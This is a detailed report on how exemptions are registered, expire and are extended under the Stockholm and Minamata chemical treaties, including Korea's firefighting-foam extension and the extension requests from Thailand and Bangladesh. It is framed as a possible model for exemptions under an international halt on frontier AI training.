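# Expiry and extension of exemptions under the Stockholm and Minamata conventions, and their use as a model for AI training exemptions

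## The two treaties and the exemptions they allow

The Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants and the Minamata Convention on Mercury are United Nations treaties that ban or restrict toxic substances. Each lets a country continue a banned use for a limited time, normally five years, if it registers an exemption. The exemption then expires unless the treaty's parties (the states and regional organisations, such as the European Union, bound by it) agree to extend it.

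Governments would face the same problem under a halt on frontier AI training, an international agreement to stop training AI models beyond a set level of capability or computing power. They would have to decide whether to allow exceptions and how to end them. A training exemption is permission for a training run that the halt would otherwise forbid. No international halt is in force as of December 2026, so there is no record of training exemptions to study. The last part of this report assesses whether the two chemicals treaties are a good model for such exemptions.

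### Why governments banned POPs and mercury

Persistent organic pollutants, or POPs, are toxic carbon-based chemicals that break down slowly and build up in living things. The treaty's preamble, reprinted in Stockholm Convention (2020), sets out the case for an international ban. Air, water and migratory species carry POPs across borders, and the chemicals accumulate in ecosystems far from where they were released. A country that bans a POP at home therefore still receives it from abroad. The parties expressed particular concern about the Arctic, where POPs become more concentrated at each step up the food chain and contaminate the traditional foods of indigenous communities.

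Governments adopted the Stockholm Convention on 22 May 2001, and it entered into force on 17 May 2004. It initially covered twelve substances, known as the dirty dozen, including the insecticide DDT and the polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) found in older electrical equipment. The treaty had 186 parties by May 2025, according to *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025), a report by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental negotiations. That month, the parties agreed to add the pesticide chlorpyrifos and two groups of industrial chemicals, all with exemptions. The United States has not ratified the treaty.

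Mercury is an element, so it never breaks down. It can harm the developing brain before birth, and in adults researchers have linked it to nerve damage, heart disease and lower fertility. According to the Minamata Convention website, the treaty is named after Minamata Bay in Japan, where industrial wastewater containing mercury poisoned thousands of people in the mid-twentieth century. Mercury also travels long distances through the atmosphere, so no government can solve the problem alone.

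States first tried voluntary measures to control mercury. In 2009 the governing council of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that these had not been enough and called for a binding treaty, according to the introduction to Minamata Convention (2024), the secretariat's edition of the text. Governments adopted the Minamata convention on 10 October 2013, and it entered into force on 16 August 2017. Trinidad and Tobago became its 154th party on 24 September 2026. The United States is a party to the Minamata convention.

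### Who decides

Each treaty has a Conference of the Parties (COP), a meeting of all parties that normally takes place every two years. The COP adds substances or uses to the treaty's annexes, and only it can extend an exemption. When Stockholm's parties amend an annex, they must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, three-fourths of the parties present and voting can adopt the amendment. Minamata's parties have not yet settled their general voting rules. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *6th Meeting of the Conference of the Parties to the Minamata Convention* (2025) reports that the option of voting on matters of substance was still in brackets, which usually mark disagreement, and that delegates postponed it to the seventh meeting.

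Stockholm's COP takes its scientific advice from the POPs Review Committee (POPRC), a body of 31 experts in chemical assessment or management. Governments nominate the members and the COP appoints them, with seats spread across regions. The committee aims for consensus but can decide by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach one. It assesses chemicals and recommends listings and exemptions, but the COP can decide otherwise.

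The secretariats receive notifications from parties and circulate documents before meetings. They also keep the public registers, which list each party's exemptions and their expiry dates.

### How a ban takes effect

Under the Stockholm Convention a ban starts with a listing, the COP decision that adds a chemical to one of three annexes. Annex A is for elimination, Annex B for restriction and Annex C for the reduction of unintentional releases, such as the dioxins that form in waste incinerators. Article 8 of the Stockholm Convention lays down the steps:

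1. A party proposes a chemical, and the secretariat checks that the proposal contains the required information.
2. The POPRC applies screening criteria for persistence, build-up in living things, long-range transport and harm. A chemical counts as persistent, for example, if its half-life is more than two months in water or more than six months in soil. The committee may also accept other evidence of persistence.
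3. The committee prepares a risk profile to establish whether the chemical's long-range transport is likely to cause enough harm to warrant global action. Lack of full scientific certainty is not a ground for stopping here.
4. The committee prepares a risk management evaluation, which covers possible controls and their social and economic effects, and makes its recommendation.
5. The COP decides whether to list the chemical, in which annex, and with which exemptions.

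The listing process can be slow, and the COP decides chemical by chemical whether to allow exemptions. The POPRC reviewed short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals with uses from leather-making to metalworking, for ten years before recommending that they be listed. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the COP listed them in 2017 with several exemptions. In 2022 it listed PFHxS, another industrial chemical, with none.

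A listing takes effect one year after the UN Secretary-General, the treaty's depositary, communicates it to the parties. During that year, any party can opt out by written notice. A state can also declare, when it joins, that a change to Annex A, B or C will bind it only if it ratifies that change separately.

The Minamata Convention has no counterpart to the POPRC. It restricts particular uses of mercury rather than banning it entirely, and gives most of those uses a phase-out date. Annex A covers products, which parties may not allow anyone to manufacture, import or export after the phase-out date. That date was 2020 for most batteries and for ordinary mercury thermometers, and it is 2027 for several types of fluorescent lamp. Annex B covers manufacturing processes, in which parties may not allow the use of mercury after the date. The date was 2018 for the production of acetaldehyde, an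 industrial chemical, and 2025 for chlor-alkali production, which makes chlorine and caustic soda.

Any party can propose adding a product or process to the annexes. The proposal must include information on mercury-free alternatives, and the COP must consider whether these are technically and economically feasible. Some uses enter the annexes without an end date and get one later. For years, dental amalgam, the mercury alloy in silver-coloured fillings, was subject only to measures to reduce its use. In November 2025, the sixth COP agreed to phase it out by 2034.

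Minamata's parties can opt out of amendments too. The sixth COP's changes to Annex A enter into force on 23 March 2027 for parties that have not refused them, according to a letter from the secretariat (Minamata Convention, 2026). Parties that reserved the right to ratify each amendment are not bound by it until they do. Trinidad and Tobago, the newest party, made this reservation, declaring that no annex amendment will apply to it until it consents (depositary's notice, United Nations, *Trinidad and Tobago*, 2026).

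### Why there are exemptions, and of what kinds

Exemptions exist mainly for practical reasons. The Stockholm secretariat's page *Specific Exemptions* explains that they cover uses for which alternatives do not yet exist or are not readily available. Cost also matters. Parties may use DDT, for instance, only where they lack locally safe, effective and affordable alternatives. When Stockholm's COP considers an extension, it must also take account of the special circumstances of developing countries and countries with economies in transition.

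Exemptions also made it easier for states to join. The Stockholm Convention forbids reservations, which let a state accept a treaty while declining part of it. A government whose industry still depended on a listed chemical could instead register an exemption when it joined. Without one, it would have had to stay out or break the treaty from its first day. Nobody knows how many states would otherwise have stayed out, but major states have used the equivalent option under Minamata. Fourteen parties, including China, India and the United States, had registered exemptions by August 2025, according to the Minamata Convention's *Extension of exemptions pursuant to article 6 of the Convention* (2025).

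The word "exemption" covers several arrangements, which differ in who may use them and in when they end.

| Kind of permission | Who may use it | When it ends | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific exemption (Stockholm, Annexes A and B) | Parties on the register | Normally five years after the listing takes effect, unless the COP extends it | UV-328, a plastics additive, in blood collection tubes |
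| Acceptable purpose (Stockholm, Annex B) | Parties that notify the secretariat | No automatic date | DDT against disease-carrying insects |
| General exemption for laboratory research (Stockholm) | All parties, without registration | No automatic date | A small quantity of a banned pesticide as a reference standard |
| General exemption for articles already in use (Stockholm) | All parties, in many cases after notifying the secretariat | Usually no automatic date; a 2025 target for PCB equipment | PCBs in existing electrical transformers |
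| Exemption from a phase-out date (Minamata) | Parties on the register | Five years after the phase-out date; the COP can extend it once | Chlor-alkali production in Peru, until 2030 |

Specific exemptions are the ordinary kind under Stockholm, although the COP has set individual, later expiry dates for some of them. Acceptable purposes are rare. *Ongoing GMP efforts of the Stockholm Convention Secretariat* (Ohno Woodall, 2026) showed that only two entries remain in Annex B, DDT and the industrial chemical PFOS with its related compounds. PFOS has an acceptable purpose in bait for leaf-cutting ants and specific exemptions for metal plating and fire-fighting foam, so one chemical can have both kinds of permission at the same time.

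The general exemptions cover cases where a ban would achieve little or would be very hard to carry out. Laboratory research uses small quantities, and chemists need reference samples of a pollutant to detect it. The exemption for articles in use means governments do not have to remove a newly listed chemical from every car, cable and building that already contains it, but it does not cover new articles.

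Minamata also excludes some products from Annex A, so the phase-out dates never apply to them. The list, reproduced in the UK government's (2024) publication of the amended annex, includes products essential for civil protection and military uses, products for research, products used in traditional or religious practices, and vaccines that contain thiomersal, a mercury-based preservative. A party needs no exemption for these products, according to the secretariat's registration form, the Minamata Convention's *Registration of Exemption for Article 4*. The party also does not have to justify them again after five years.

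### Expiry by default and continuation by default

These permissions differ most in what happens if the parties do nothing. Stockholm's specific exemptions and Minamata's exemptions from phase-out dates end unless the parties act to continue them (expiry by default). Acceptable purposes, laboratory research and the products outside Minamata's Annex A remain permitted unless the parties act to end the permission (continuation by default).

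The default matters most when the parties disagree. If a COP cannot agree on whether to continue a permission, a specific exemption lapses on its expiry date, because the country that wanted more time needed a decision to extend it. An acceptable purpose remains in force, however, and the countries opposed to it would have to amend Annex B to remove it, by consensus or by a three-fourths majority. A party that still wanted the use could then opt out of the amendment.

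One Stockholm provision combines the two. A party may allow a factory to use certain listed chemicals as closed-system intermediates, which means that a contained process on a single site turns them into something else. The permission ends after ten years unless the party sends a new notification. A new notification extends it for another ten years, unless the COP decides otherwise after a review. The party can renew the permission repeatedly in this way and doesn't need anyone's approval to do so.

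Permission to use DDT continues by default. Its use against the insects that spread malaria and other diseases is an acceptable purpose, not a specific exemption, so the five-year limit has never applied to it. DDT once had specific exemptions for use as a raw material in making the pesticide dicofol and other chemicals, but the Stockholm Convention secretariat lists these as no longer available. The COP must evaluate the continued need for DDT at least every three years. After each evaluation, countries on the DDT register may keep using it unless the COP decides to withdraw the permission.

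## How Stockholm exemptions are registered, expire and are extended

Article 4 of the Stockholm Convention contains the main rules on specific exemptions. A party obtains an exemption by writing to the secretariat and needs no approval. To keep the exemption past its expiry date, however, the party must file a report at least a year before a meeting of the Conference of the Parties (COP), and the COP must agree. Only the Republic of Korea had used this extension procedure by May 2026.

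### The nine paragraphs of Article 4

Paragraphs 1 and 2 create the public register, which lists the types of exemption available, each party's exemptions and their expiry dates. The register leaves out permissions that every party may use, such as the one for laboratory research, so it isn't a full record of who still uses a banned chemical.

Under paragraph 3 of Article 4, a state registers by notifying the secretariat in writing that it wants one or more of the exemptions listed in Annex A or Annex B. It does not have to prove a need, and Article 4 gives neither the secretariat nor the COP a power to refuse the registration. The COP controls exemptions earlier, when it decides which ones to list in the annexes.

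Read literally, paragraph 3 applies only to a state joining the treaty. For chemicals added later, the annex entries refer existing parties to the Article 4 procedure. For example, the entry for the insecticide chlorpyrifos, reproduced in the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025), ends production and use except by parties that have notified the secretariat under Article 4. Before notifying the secretariat, a government may have to find out who in the country uses the chemical. After the 2025 listings, South Africa's Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment published a notice explaining the exemptions and asking for information.

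Under paragraph 4, a registration expires five years after the treaty enters into force "with respect to a particular chemical". The five years start when the listing takes effect, not when the party registers, so a party that registers in the fourth year has about a year left. Parties can register late, and in May 2015 the COP reminded them that they could still do so for endosulfan, an insecticide it had listed in 2011. A party may also choose an earlier expiry date for its own registration.

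Paragraphs 5 to 7 deal with extensions. Paragraph 5 told the COP to set up a review process at its first meeting. Paragraph 6 requires the party to submit a report justifying its continuing need for the exemption, and allows the COP to make recommendations to that party. Paragraph 7 lets the COP extend the expiry date by up to five years at the party's request. An extension applies only to the party that requested it, so the COP can't use this paragraph to give every holder of an exemption more time at once.

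Article 4 sets no limit on the number of extensions, and nothing in paragraph 7 rules out a second request. The Minamata Convention, by contrast, expressly allows only one extension. The five-year limit in paragraph 7 could conceivably be read as a limit on the total length of all extensions, and a European Commission paper described exemptions as lasting five years and extendable for five more. No party to the Stockholm Convention has yet asked for a second extension, so the COP has not had to settle the point.

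Paragraph 8 allows a party to withdraw its registration at any time by written notice. Once no party remains registered for an exemption, paragraph 9 bars new registrations for it. An exemption can therefore end before its five years are up, and a party that gives up its registration may be unable to get it back. In 2015 the COP applied paragraph 9 to six groups of uses of PFOS, including carpets, textiles and paper packaging, in a decision available on InforMEA, a portal for environmental treaties.

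### Working out the dates for chlorpyrifos

The exemptions for chlorpyrifos, for example, follow the ordinary five-year rule, and the annex sets no separate end date for any of them. When the COP listed chlorpyrifos in May 2025, it allowed continued use against named pests on named crops, such as termites in barley and scale insects on citrus trees. It also allowed use against leaf-cutting ants, locusts and cattle ticks, and to protect wood in building foundations.

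The dates follow in four steps:

1. **Entry into force.** The UN Secretary-General communicated the listing to the parties on 16 December 2025. It takes effect one year later, on 16 December 2026, for parties that have not opted out and do not have to ratify it separately.
2. **Expiry.** Five years from then is 16 December 2031.
3. **Last COP before expiry.** The Stockholm Convention secretariat has announced COP-13 for 19 to 30 April 2027. With a meeting every two years, COP-14 falls in 2029 and COP-15 in 2031. If COP-15 also meets in the spring, it will be the last one before the exemptions expire.
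4. **Deadline for a request.** A party has to submit its report at least 12 months before that meeting, so by about April 2030.

A government will therefore have about three years and four months of experience with the ban when it has to decide whether to ask for more time. It will have to predict its needs some 20 months ahead, and during those months a new pesticide might reach the market or an expected replacement might fail.

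The gap can be longer for other chemicals because expiry dates do not line up with COPs. If an exemption expires just before a COP, the previous meeting was almost two years earlier, and the request was due a year before that. The party therefore has to file almost three years before expiry, when the ban has been in force for little more than two years. A party that misses the deadline can't wait for the next regular meeting, because its exemption will have expired by then.

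Parties that have to ratify each amendment separately have a later starting date, because a listing enters into force for them on the ninetieth day after they deposit their ratification with the UN. A party that deposited its ratification of the chlorpyrifos listing on 1 June 2028 would be bound from 30 August 2028. If its five years ran from that date, as Korea's case suggests they would, it could keep an exemption until 30 August 2033, about 20 months longer than most other parties.

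### How a party asks for more time

The Stockholm Convention's *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions* sets out the request procedure, with a deadline for each step counted back from the meeting of the Conference of the Parties (COP).

| Step | Latest time before the COP | Chlorpyrifos, if COP-15 opens in late April 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| The party sends its report to the secretariat | 12 months | Late April 2030 |
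| The secretariat circulates the report and asks for other relevant information | 11 months | Late May 2030 |
| Parties and observers respond | 6 months | Late October 2030 |
| The secretariat sends all parties the report and the responses, translated where necessary | 5 months | Late November 2030 |
| The secretariat circulates its own review | 3 months | Late January 2031 |
| The COP decides | At the meeting | April or May 2031 |
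| The exemption expires unless the COP has extended it | Not applicable | 16 December 2031 |

In its report, the party has to justify its continuing need for the exemption. The procedure prescribes no format for the report, although the COP endorsed a request form in 2005. The secretariat then reviews the available information, including information on technology, costs, the availability of alternatives and options for controlling emissions.

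Article 4 sets no test that an extension request must pass. The party does not have to prove that no alternative exists, reduce its use in the meantime or present a plan for stopping. The article's only instruction on how to weigh a request concerns developing countries and economies in transition. The COP could in principle grant five years to a party with a weak case and refuse a party with a strong one.

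The secretariat prepares the review. Unlike in the listing process, the POPRC has no role, so no scientific committee has to advise the COP on whether the party needs more time.

The COP can arrange a more demanding review outside the Article 4 procedure for extensions, and has done so for PFOA, a group of industrial chemicals. For a review of certain PFOA exemptions, it asked the POPRC for a report with any recommendations in time for COP-13, according to InforMEA. The Stockholm Convention's *Call for information in follow-up to twelfth meeting* (2025) also invited parties registered for one pharmaceutical use of PFOA-related chemicals to submit a justification of their need by 1 December 2025.

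The parties took ten years to make the extension procedure permanent, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Decisions*. The first Conference of the Parties (COP) adopted most of the procedure in 2005 but left two paragraphs unresolved. The second COP added criteria for the review, and the third adopted a revised process with an expiry date in 2007.

In decision SC-4/3, the fourth COP moved the expiry date of the procedure for extending exemptions to 2015 and noted that all the registered exemptions for the treaty's original chemicals had been cancelled. The procedure still had a purpose because the COP was adding new chemicals, some of them with new exemptions. In 2015, decision SC-7/1 removed the expiry date, though the COP can still review and amend the procedure. No party had yet obtained an extension through it.

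### The Republic of Korea's firefighting foams

Korea's request concerned foams containing PFOA and PFOS, which firefighters use on liquid fuel fires and to suppress fuel vapour. The exemptions covered foam in installed systems, both fixed and mobile. When the COP listed PFOS in 2009, it allowed the use of PFOS in these foams as an acceptable purpose, with no automatic end date. In 2019 the COP changed this to a specific exemption, and at the same meeting it listed PFOA with an exemption for the same kind of foam.

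Korea's exemptions were due to expire on 2 June 2026, later than the 2019 decisions would suggest. If the UN had taken as long to communicate those decisions as it did for chlorpyrifos, they would have come into force around the end of 2020, and the five years would have ended around the end of 2025. The changes probably bound Korea later than most parties, as would happen if Korea had to ratify the amendments separately. A table of Korean rules in seminar material from Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2024) dates Korea's restriction on PFOS to 3 June 2021, and five years from that date end on 2 June 2026.

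Like Korea, the European Union still had foam to replace, and in April 2024 it considered requesting an extension, according to the European Commission's *Possible extension of the specific exemption for PFOA in fire-fighting foams* (2024). EU law allowed PFOA foam in installed systems only until 4 July 2025, and many operators were struggling to meet the deadline. An expert working for the petrochemical industry estimated that between 4,700 and 11,800 fixed systems in the EU still needed to switch, but the Commission marked this figure as unverified.

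An extension would have kept those operators within the law. The Commission also thought it would discourage them from switching to foams based on another group of fluorinated chemicals, which the EU was about to restrict too. Operators who switched would have had to replace their foam twice. The drawbacks it listed were the precedent set by making the first request under the treaty, the complicated procedure and the lack of time. The Commission discussed an extension with national authorities on 17 April 2024 and calculated that a request had to reach the secretariat before 28 April.

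The Commission suggested requesting an extension if member states agreed. It also said the EU could avoid a request by raising the amount of PFOA that EU law allows as an unintentional trace in these foams. Some foams containing PFOA as an impurity would then no longer need an exemption. The EU does not appear among the parties that have asked for an extension.

Korea did ask. The Stockholm Convention's *Requests for extension of an exemption in the Register* documents the case:

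- **8 May 2024:** The secretariat circulated Korea's initial requests and the reports justifying them.
- **1 July to 30 October 2024:** Guatemala, Nigeria, Myanmar, the European Union and Peru submitted information, in that order. Peru's submission is dated two days after the six-month deadline, but the COP took note of it with the others.
- **10 December 2024:** The secretariat circulated revised requests from Korea, less than five months before the COP.
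- **27 December 2024:** Korea supplied additional information.
- **24 January 2025:** The secretariat sent parties and observers its review, four days before the three-month deadline.

All five submissions therefore predate Korea's revised requests. The procedure has no second round of comments when a party changes its request, so other governments had to address any new points at the meeting.

The stated reason for the extension was existing stocks. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025), Korea had already prohibited the manufacture, import and sale of PFOA and PFOS for use in firefighting foams, but it still held stockpiles and said it might need more time to manage them in an environmentally sound way. In the meantime, petrochemical plants, airports and other sites might use the foam in a large fire if the available alternatives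 did not work well enough.

The EU settled its position on 23 April 2025, five days before the COP opened, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/868* (2025). It gave three reasons for accepting Korea's request: Korea needed time to phase in alternatives, the extension would apply only to Korea, and the request complied with the procedure in decisions SC-4/3 and SC-7/1. An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025), had said that Korea needed time to identify alternatives. The Council's text referred to phasing them in and added details about stockpiles. This argument was narrower because it concerned foam that Korea already had rather than a search for a new product.

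The COP took up the request on 30 April. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, many delegates had reservations about the continued use of PFOA and about the precedent of adding exceptions after a listing. The concern about precedent only partly applies to Korea's request, because Korea wanted to extend an exemption from the original listing, and the treaty had allowed extensions since 2001. Still, no party had received one before, and later applicants could cite the decision. At the same meeting, parties did add a new exemption to an existing listing, for the plastics additive UV-328.

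A smaller negotiating group, co-chaired by delegates from Finland and the Gambia, discussed the request on 2 May. Participants suggested limiting the scope or length of the extension and applying it only to Korea. The full COP adopted the decision later that day. Observers lamented the continued use of PFOA in these foams.

Decision SC-12/1 extended both of Korea's exemptions by four years, to 2 June 2030, one year less than the treaty allows. The shorter period may reflect the objections, although Korea had also revised its requests before the meeting. The decision did not reopen the exemption for other parties whose five years had ended, because their registrations expired under paragraph 4 regardless of Korea's extension.

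An extension under the treaty may also require a change in national law. The Commission had expected to amend the EU's regulation if it obtained an extension. Korea revised its domestic list of POPs and exemptions on 29 April 2026, about five weeks before the original expiry date, according to Enviliance's *South Korea officially promulgated the revised list of regulated POPs* (2026). Enviliance also reported that the draft rules included a revised exemption for PFOA.

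Korea could request another extension. The last COP before its new expiry date should be COP-14 in 2029, so the request would be due in 2028.

No party appears to have requested an extension for consideration at COP-13. The meeting opens on 19 April 2027, so requests were due by 19 April 2026. In May 2026 the Stockholm Convention secretariat still listed only Korea's request and described the procedure as having been used once.

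This is weak evidence that parties no longer want extensions, because few exemptions were due for a decision at COP-13. The COP had listed only PFHxS in 2022, without any exemptions. It listed three more chemicals in May 2023, but under the ordinary rule their exemptions could not expire before May 2029. Requests for the chemicals listed in 2023 and 2025 will better show how often parties ask for more time and how often the COP agrees.

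### Why one objection can stop an extension

Article 4 does not specify how the COP should decide on an extension. The three-fourths majority described earlier applies to amendments, and the European Commission did not consider an extension to be an amendment. It reasoned that the COP could change the expiry date of the PFOA exemption without amending the treaty, because the annex entry for PFOA does not state how long the exemption lasts.

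Decisions on extensions fall under the COP's general rules of procedure, which parties have not finished negotiating. Paragraph 1 of rule 45, on voting, was still in brackets (not yet agreed) at COP-12, and delegates put it on the agenda for COP-13. Until parties agree on it, the COP has to decide on extensions by consensus, which means that no party formally objects when the COP adopts a decision, even if some do not support it.

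A party making a request therefore needs more than majority support. The European Union would have as many votes as it has member states in the treaty if the matter were put to a vote, but under consensus a single small country can block a request that the EU supports. The applicant has to find out who might object and persuade them not to, perhaps by accepting a shorter period or a narrower use. Korea succeeded even though many delegates had reservations, because none of them pressed the matter far enough to block the decision.

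A party that objects is in a strong legal position. It does not need allies, evidence that alternatives work, or a proposal to offer in return. If it maintains its objection until the meeting ends and no further COP takes place before the expiry date, the exemption lapses. Its reasons for holding back are likely to be political. It may want the applicant's support on another issue, or expect to need an extension itself one day.

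The rules for listing a chemical give a lone objector less power. In 2015 India blocked consensus on listing pentachlorophenol, which some countries used to treat wooden utility poles. The COP then held its first vote, according to a document published by the Austrian Parliament. It approved the listing under Article 21(3), which governs amendments, according to *Decisions taken at the 2015 Conference of the Parties* (2015), a summary by PAN International, a network that campaigns against hazardous pesticides.

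Oddly, then, a party needs consensus to keep an existing exemption, while three-fourths of the parties voting can add a new one by amending the annex, even over an objection. A party whose extension request fails could propose an amendment instead, but it might have to stop the use during the one-year wait before the amendment takes effect.

If COP-13 agreed on a voting rule that let a majority decide matters of substance, a single party could no longer block an extension. Exemptions would still expire by default, but a well-supported applicant could avoid expiry more easily.

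### How a notification renews closed-system intermediates

The rule for closed-system intermediates is almost the opposite, since a new notification renews their ten-year permission unless the COP decides otherwise. The treaty is lenient here on the expectation that no significant quantities will reach people or the environment.

Under the notes to Annexes A and B, the party's notification must include information on the quantities involved and the nature of the process. The notes set no limit on the number of renewals. Under the notes, this production and use is not a specific exemption, so the five-year limit in Article 4 doesn't apply.

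Chemicals with an asterisk after their names in Annex A can't use this route. Chlorpyrifos has one, so a company that wants to make it as an intermediate after the ban can't rely on the ten-year rule.

India used the procedure for DDT that it turned into the pesticide dicofol. It sent the secretariat a new notification on 10 March 2014. In May 2015 the COP noted in decision SC-7/1 that the permission had been extended until 15 May 2024 on the basis of that notification. The decision only recorded the renewal, although PAN International wrote that India had been "granted an extension". The end date implies the new ten-year period had begun in May 2014, a year before the COP met.

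Consensus has the opposite effect here. Once India had sent its notification, a party that wanted to stop the production had to persuade the COP to take a decision, and India could have blocked that decision alone because the COP had no voting rule.

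## How Minamata exemptions are limited to ten years

Under Article 6 of the Minamata Convention, every exemption ends no later than ten years after the phase-out date of the product or process. A party gets up to five years by registering. It can then ask the Conference of the Parties (COP) to extend the exemption once, for up to five more years. The Stockholm Convention has no such overall limit. The Minamata COP considered its first extension requests in November 2025, from Bangladesh, India and Thailand. It granted all three, although several delegates questioned whether the requests met the treaty's criteria.

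### When and how a party registers

Under paragraph 1 of Article 6, in the treaty text published by the United Nations, a state can register for an exemption by notifying the secretariat when it becomes a party. If the COP later adds a product or process to the annexes, the party can also register for that addition until the day the amendment enters into force for that party. A party that only realises after these deadlines that it needs an exemption can't get one, whereas under Stockholm it could still register part-way through the five years.

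A party registering for a Minamata exemption must explain why it needs one, which Article 4 of the Stockholm Convention does not require at registration. However, Minamata's Article 6 gives the secretariat and the conference of the parties no power to reject a weak explanation. Parties can register for a whole category of product or for a narrower one that they define themselves, and the register distinguishes between manufacture, import and export. China registered only the manufacture of clinical thermometers and of sphygmomanometers, which measure blood pressure. The duty to explain did not stop India from registering the manufacture, import and export of every product in Part I of Annex A.

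An exemption for a manufacturing process covers only plants that existed when the treaty entered into force for the party. Article 5 bans mercury in listed processes at any newer plant and expressly rules out exemptions for such plants. For example, Peru can continue its mercury-based chlor-alkali production until 2030, but it can't build a new plant of that kind.

Article 4 of the Minamata Convention also offers an alternative to the product bans. A state that has already cut most of the listed products to minimal levels can declare that it will deal with them through its own measures. It then can't claim an exemption for any product category it handles this way.

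A party can withdraw an exemption at any time by writing to the secretariat. No party had done so by July 2025, according to the secretariat.

### The same expiry date for every party

Exemptions expire five years after the phase-out date in the annex, regardless of when the party joined, unless the party chose an earlier date. Annex A originally banned products after 2020, so first exemptions for those products ended on 31 December 2025 at the latest. India ratified the treaty on 18 June 2018, according to *Minamata Convention* (Government of India). Bangladesh deposited its ratification on 18 April 2023, according to *Bangladesh becomes party to Minamata Convention on Mercury* (Permanent Mission of Bangladesh to the United Nations, 2023). India therefore had seven and a half years between ratifying and the end of its exemptions, while Bangladesh had less than three.

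Under Stockholm, the five years appear to start later for a party that accepts a listing later, as in Korea's case. Because Minamata's date is fixed, a state can't get a later expiry date by delaying ratification, but a poor country that joins late has little time to prepare.

Annex A, as published by the UK government, sets different phase-out dates for two kinds of compact fluorescent lamp of up to 30 watts for general lighting. The date is 2020 for lamps with more than 5 milligrams of mercury, and 2025 for lamps with up to 5 milligrams and a built-in ballast (the part that regulates the current). The COP added the second kind in 2022. The Minamata Convention's *Adopted amendments to annexes A and B* gives 28 September 2023 as the date that change entered into force for most parties.

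| | More than 5 mg of mercury (2020 date) | Built-in ballast, up to 5 mg (2025 date) |
|---|---|---|
| Last chance for an existing party to register | When it joined the treaty | 28 September 2023 for most parties |
| Ban begins for parties without an exemption | 1 January 2021 | 1 January 2026 |
| First exemption ends | 31 December 2025 | 31 December 2030 |
| Last COP before that date | COP-6, November 2025 | COP-8, expected in 2029 |
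| Latest possible end of any exemption | 31 December 2030 | 31 December 2035 |

The estimate for COP-8 depends on the COP continuing to meet every two years. COP-7 will take place from 6 to 10 September 2027, according to the Zero Mercury Working Group's *Seventh Conference of the Parties of the Minamata Convention on Mercury*. Nobody seems to have registered an exemption for the lamps with the 2025 date. In August 2025 the secretariat reported that all registered exemptions for products expired that year, but an exemption for these lamps would normally run until 2030.

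The treaty allows one extension "per product per phase-out date", so each new date in the annex starts a separate ten years for the products it covers. Thailand, for example, now has an extension until 2030 for the lamps with more mercury. If the 2022 amendment also applies to Thailand, its factories have had to stop making the lamps with a built-in ballast and less mercury, even though they may still make the ones with more.

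The COP can't grant a party's request to extend an exemption past the ten-year limit. Paragraph 9 of Article 6 bars any exemption after that point, so a party that still needed the product would have to persuade the others to amend the treaty or set a new phase-out date.

### What the COP must consider

Paragraph 6 of Article 6 requires the COP to "take due account" of three kinds of information before it extends an exemption:

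- a report in which the party justifies the extension and sets out what it has done, and plans to do, to end its need for the exemption as soon as feasible
- available information, including on alternatives that contain no mercury or use less of it
- activities planned or under way to store mercury and dispose of mercury waste in an environmentally sound way

Minamata requires more information than Stockholm, which requires only the justification, but sets no standard for it. The criteria in paragraph 6 are matters for the COP to consider, so it can still approve a request from a party that has alternatives available or has no plan for its waste. Delegates at COP-6 nevertheless spoke of requests meeting or failing the criteria, as if they were conditions.

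The COP has less freedom over the length of an extension. Paragraph 6 allows it to extend an exemption "for five years unless the Party requests a shorter period". On a natural reading, the COP can't cut a five-year request to three years on its own initiative, as Stockholm's COP could have done with Korea's. Delegates who want a shorter extension have to persuade the applicant to ask for one. An applicant that agrees can't request the remaining years later, because it has used its only extension.

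### Thailand, Bangladesh and India ask for more time

The secretariat asked parties to send their requests by 8 September 2025, eight weeks before the meeting opened. The COP's rules of procedure require documents six weeks in advance, and the secretariat needed two more weeks to process them.

**Thailand** sent its request on 25 July. It asked for five more years for six categories, which the Minamata Convention's *Request to extend the exemptions pursuant to paragraph 6 of article 6* (2025) lists:

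- switches and relays
- compact fluorescent lamps
- linear fluorescent lamps
- fluorescent lamps for electronic displays
- high-pressure mercury vapour lamps
- non-electronic measuring devices, such as barometers and thermometers

Thailand's main reason was that it had not finished the necessary laws. In March 2024 it had announced an industrial standard restricting mercury in products, and it had consulted the public on a regulation requiring electrical equipment to comply. It still had to issue the regulation, create customs codes for mercury products and prepare its testing laboratories. Its law on industrial standards contained no power to ban mercury vapour lamps, which can't work without mercury. A two-year national study, due to start in mid-2025, was meant to inform the remaining rules. Thailand also said that alternatives needed more testing for efficiency and accuracy.

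Thailand's figures on alternatives suggest that it could already have managed without some of these products. Officials had identified 45 factories involved in making electrical switches and fluorescent lamps between 2017 and 2024, and only one used mercury as a raw material. The medical regulator had 123 registrations for electronic thermometers, none for mercury thermometers and one for a mercury sphygmomanometer. Thailand nevertheless wanted until the end of 2030 to study, consult on and publish a ban on both mercury instruments.

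This is a reasonable argument for time to legislate, but it only weakly supports a continuing need for mercury thermometers. Thailand did answer the question about waste in some detail, describing its codes for industrial mercury waste and its rules for hazardous household waste. It admitted that smaller local authorities lacked the knowledge and capacity to apply them.

**Bangladesh** submitted its request by the September deadline and sent an updated version on 15 September. In the Minamata Convention's *Request to extend the exemptions pursuant to paragraph 6 of article 6* (2025), it asked for five more years for all nine product categories with a 2020 phase-out date, including batteries, pesticides and cosmetics such as skin-lightening creams. For six of the nine, it wanted to continue manufacture and export as well as import. At the meeting, Bangladesh asked for seven categories, citing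 a lack of up-to-date market data or of affordable alternatives, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 4 November 2025* (2025).

The written request gave the COP very little to assess. Its answers on the three points were as follows:

- **Need and plans:** Bangladesh had applied to the treaty's Specific International Programme, which funds capacity building, for a project to assess its stocks and promote alternatives. It did not get the money. With five more years it would look for funding, survey the market, test and promote alternatives, and raise awareness.
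- **Alternatives:** It lacked market research and reviewed information on alternatives because of financial constraints.
- **Storage and waste:** It did not have enough data on mercury stocks or on products at the end of their life, and disposal remained a challenge.

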